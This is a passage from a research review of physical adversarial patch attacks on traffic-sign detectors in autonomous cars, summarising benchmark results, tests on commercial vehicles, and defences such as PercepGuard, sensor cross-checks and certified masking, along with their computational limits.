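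They then designed one patch for each of 100 kinds of sign, with full access to the detector and five example images per kind. The table shows the percentage of signs that three detectors missed or misidentified, with and without adversarial training on patches.

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, trained | YOLOF, trained | DINO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
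| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| 10×10 inches | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
| 10×20 inches | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Two of 10×20 inches | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 | 3.6 |

The smallest patch raised the error rate of the ordinary detectors by only 11 to 18 percentage points. Two large patches were much more effective, and Hingun and colleagues note that these are close in size to those used in earlier successful attacks on stop signs.

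They also compared realistic patches with the simpler method of pasting an artificial sign onto a background, using a version of the benchmark with 11 groups of signs. With a 10×10-inch patch, the attack success rate against Faster R-CNN was 73.1% on artificial signs and 39.2% on real ones, and against YOLOF it was 88.6% and 38.9%. The results on artificial signs also didn't reliably predict which real signs were easiest to attack.

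Lighting affected the attack's success rate more than angle did. Without the lighting adjustment, the rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. The loss of contrast may explain this, because a patch in dull light can't show the full range of colours the attacker chose.

Adversarial training looks very effective in these tests, but the results for DINO are suspicious because, after training, it made fewer mistakes on signs with patches than on clean ones. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches. It may have learned that a patch indicates a sign, in which case a patch placed elsewhere could cause a false detection.

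To look for hidden weaknesses, they designed a separate patch for each sign. On the version with 11 groups, the smallest patch succeeded against 16.0% of signs with the trained Faster R-CNN, up from 5.1%, and against 2.7% with the trained DINO, up from 0.1%. These rates are only the best their search found, though they call them an upper limit on the success of any attack. They also say the defence needs further research before anyone can fully trust it. Their tests didn't include any defence that removes patches, so the results don't show whether NutNet or NAPGuard would do as well on road signs as on people.

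## From a single image to a moving vehicle

A car travelling at 30 mph takes about 3.7 seconds to reach a stop sign 50 metres away, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 112 frames of the sign in that time. The detector processes every frame, a tracker links the boxes across frames into one object, and a planner decides when to brake. Some cars also keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, or check the camera's detections against radar, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) or a map. An attack can therefore fool the detector on most frames without making the car miss the stop. Even a defence that works on most frames can let through a single false detection that makes the car brake.

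### Tracking and braking distance

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Most other research measured only how often a detector failed on individual frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such failures would make a car run a stop sign.

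Researchers printed stop signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then reproduced these detection rates in a driving simulator with a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo, and conventional speed and steering controllers. The most effective attack had a 71.2% success rate against its detector, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

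The attacks worked best at distances where the car didn't yet need to brake. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack on YOLOv3 cut the detection rate at 20 to 25 metres from 80.1% to 38.2%, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker therefore picked up the sign in time.

A tracker also keeps an object for a set number of frames after the detector loses it, so *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) counts only attacks that last longer than this. If a detector misses the object in each frame independently with a probability of 60%, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The simulator dropped detections at random in a similar way. Real misses probably come in longer runs, because neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a real attack might break a track more often than in the simulation.

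Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for the rest of the driving system, and the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points. Tracking protected the car much less against this attack than against earlier ones designed without tracking in mind.

Attackers can also target the tracker. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, notes that Apollo and Autoware, another open driving system, are less likely to link a new detection to an existing track if its label differs. An attacker who makes the label switch back and forth, for example with patches on a screen, could make the tracker drop the object or treat it as a new one.

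### Published attacks on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on cars already on sale. They used four of five models (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson), but did not say which four, under an agreement with the manufacturers. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits.

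The researchers reproduced three hiding attacks that had previously worked on models the attackers had no access to: the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues made for detectors, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack called FTE. They designed each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of attack, source model, sign and car. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which would not necessarily cause a crash.

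Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed against all four cars here.

With only 30 combinations, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, even if each combination counts as an independent trial. The attackers also had no access to the cars' models, so the result is weak evidence about an attack optimised on a car's own system. The low speed probably helped the cars, because from 50 metres away they had the sign in view for about 22 seconds. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that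 figure includes every car the five brands sold, and they did not test one of those brands.

### How remembering a sign changes the odds

One possible reason for the low success rate is that some cars store a sign's position. To test this, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored after 60 seconds, whereas trackers typically keep an object for three seconds at most.

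If a car remembers signs, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ,

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

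With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%. An average over frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to printed stop signs, using attacks designed with full access to the detector. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Estimate with sign memory |
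|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 |

For the appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, the estimate with sign memory was 87.6%, almost twice that for its hiding attack.

The formula may underestimate hiding attacks, because a patch that works at one distance is more likely to work at the next. Memory also can't explain all the results from the commercial cars. All six attacks on the car without memory failed, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it.

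A vehicle's memory of earlier detections also affects defences. A defence against a hiding attack may only need to reveal the sign once, but a defence against a fake sign has to suppress it every time.

Fake signs have worked much better on commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti but are detected as traffic signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign. The patterns succeeded 97% of the time against two commercial systems. In simulated driving, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while the earlier attacks in the comparison caused none. This fits the prediction that memory makes appearing attacks more effective,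 although the new design method could also explain the result.

### Checking whether an object moves like its label

Some defences look for contradictions in what the vehicle perceives over time. PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, developed, checks whether an object's motion fits its label. A car ahead usually has a wide box near the middle of the image. A pedestrian on the pavement has a tall, narrow box that drifts towards the edge as the vehicle approaches. PercepGuard uses such differences as follows:

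1. The tracker supplies a sequence of boxes for each object, bᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ, hᵢ, wᵢ), where x and y give the centre of the box and h and w its height and width.
2. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, uses the boxes to predict a label c′.
3. After a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm if c′ differs from the detector's label c.

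The network can also use the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed. For example, if an object classified as a person stays directly in front of a vehicle travelling at 40 mph, it is probably a car.

Man and colleagues digitally added patches to real driving videos to make the detector label cars as people. PercepGuard caught more than 99% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade it and raised false alarms on 5% of clean objects. When the attacker also optimised the patch to evade PercepGuard, the defence caught 85.7% of attacks with the largest patch. A version that used the two speeds caught 99.4% in simulated driving, with false alarms on about 8% of objects. Since this test used different videos, the speeds may not account for the whole improvement. The detection rate fell to 85.3% if the attacker could falsify the vehicle's speed sensor as well as the camera image,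 and to 72.7% if the attacker could also falsify the LiDAR data.

In road tests, the researchers used a monitor or a projector to display attacks on the back of a truck. PercepGuard caught 43 of the 45 attacks. It missed the other two when both vehicles were moving at only 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

Man and colleagues state that five frames are enough for PercepGuard, which would take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But they tested this on videos with only five frames per second, where five frames cover about a second. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so PercepGuard might need more frames at the higher rate. A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a busy street, where a vehicle may track dozens of objects. The researchers recommend telling the planner about the anomaly instead of making the vehicle ignore the object.

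Other researchers have had less success with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781. This score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector that caught 99% of attacks with 5% false alarms would score about 0.97 on equal numbers of clean and attacked sequences. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted boxes slightly without changing their labels, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacks systems that follow a person or object by camera. PercepGuard detected one version of this attack 2.8% of the time, which is less than its usual false alarm rate.

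PercepGuard can't detect a hiding attack, because an object that the detector misses has no track to check. It also helps little when an attack turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign, since both stand at the roadside and move across the image in the same way. A check for sudden changes of label could help. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a case where a driving system based on a language model caught such a change. But if a sticker causes the wrong label from the first frame, the label may never change.

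### When every sensor sees the same altered object

Comparing sensors works only if the attack affects them differently. *AD$^2$* (2026) proposes a classifier to detect inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses motion to predict where objects should appear in LiDAR data, and reports detecting 98% of fake cars. These checks suit attacks that tamper with one sensor or begin partway through a drive. A printed patch or a sign with misleading written instructions is part of the scene, so every camera that faces it photographs the same pattern or text in every frame.

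LiDAR can help when a patterned shirt hides a pedestrian from the camera, because the shirt doesn't change the shape of the body. It helps much less with signs. It can confirm a flat board at the roadside, but a billboard with a fake stop sign on it is also a flat board. An attacker may also be able to change an object's shape. Man and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that hid an object from both the camera and LiDAR.

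A map doesn't depend on what the sensors see, so it could reveal that a stop sign is missing or out of place. But it may not include temporary signs, and a car that always trusted the map could ignore a real stop sign at roadworks. Cars may not make this comparison anyway. Wang and colleagues found no evidence on official websites or in manuals that 12 of the 13 leading US brands with camera-based sign recognition supplement the camera with any other source of data.

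### The time available for each frame

At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 1,000 / 30 = 33.3 milliseconds. A masking defence that runs the model 36 times, as PatchCleanser does when all the labels agree, would have to finish each run in

33.3 / 36 ≈ 0.93 milliseconds.

A detector that takes 22.5 milliseconds per image, like the one used to test ASD, would need 810 milliseconds for 36 runs, during which 24 more frames would arrive. PatchCleanser was measured at a little less, 672 milliseconds, but a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres in that time. ObjectSeeker needs 121 runs, so each would have only 0.28 milliseconds to finish before the next frame. Even without masking, PatchBlock takes 1.38 seconds on a small computer, the length of 41 frames. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues warn that certified defences might need too much computation for real-time systems such as autonomous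 vehicles.

The masked copies don't depend on each other, so several processors could work on them at once. But a vehicle may have several cameras, and if six share one processor, each gets only 5.6 milliseconds per frame, before subtracting time for tracking and planning.

Consistency checks need much less computation. PercepGuard updates a small network once per frame for each object, and the LiDAR check ran 41 times per second, or about 24 milliseconds each time.

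A slower defence could check only some of the frames. At 30 mph, a car takes 2.6 seconds to travel from 50 metres to 15 metres away from a stop sign, which is long enough for three 672-millisecond checks. If the car keeps a record of the signs it detects, one successful check might be enough to defeat a hiding attack. A fake sign could still enter that record between checks, unless the car waited for a check before accepting any new sign.

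### Evidence of use in commercial vehicles

Neither the commercial study nor the survey of certified defences names a vendor that uses a defence designed against patches. Some vendors may still use one, but outsiders can't inspect the tested systems to check. The 28 failed combinations could be due to sign memory, differences between the models in the cars and those used to design the attacks, or an undisclosed defence.

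A patch defence in one model would still leave the rest of the vehicle without a guarantee. Xiang and colleagues leave open whether certifying a whole driving system would be easier or harder than certifying one model. The vehicle could fall back on depth measurements when it can't certify the camera's result, but the proof would have to cover many more interacting parts.
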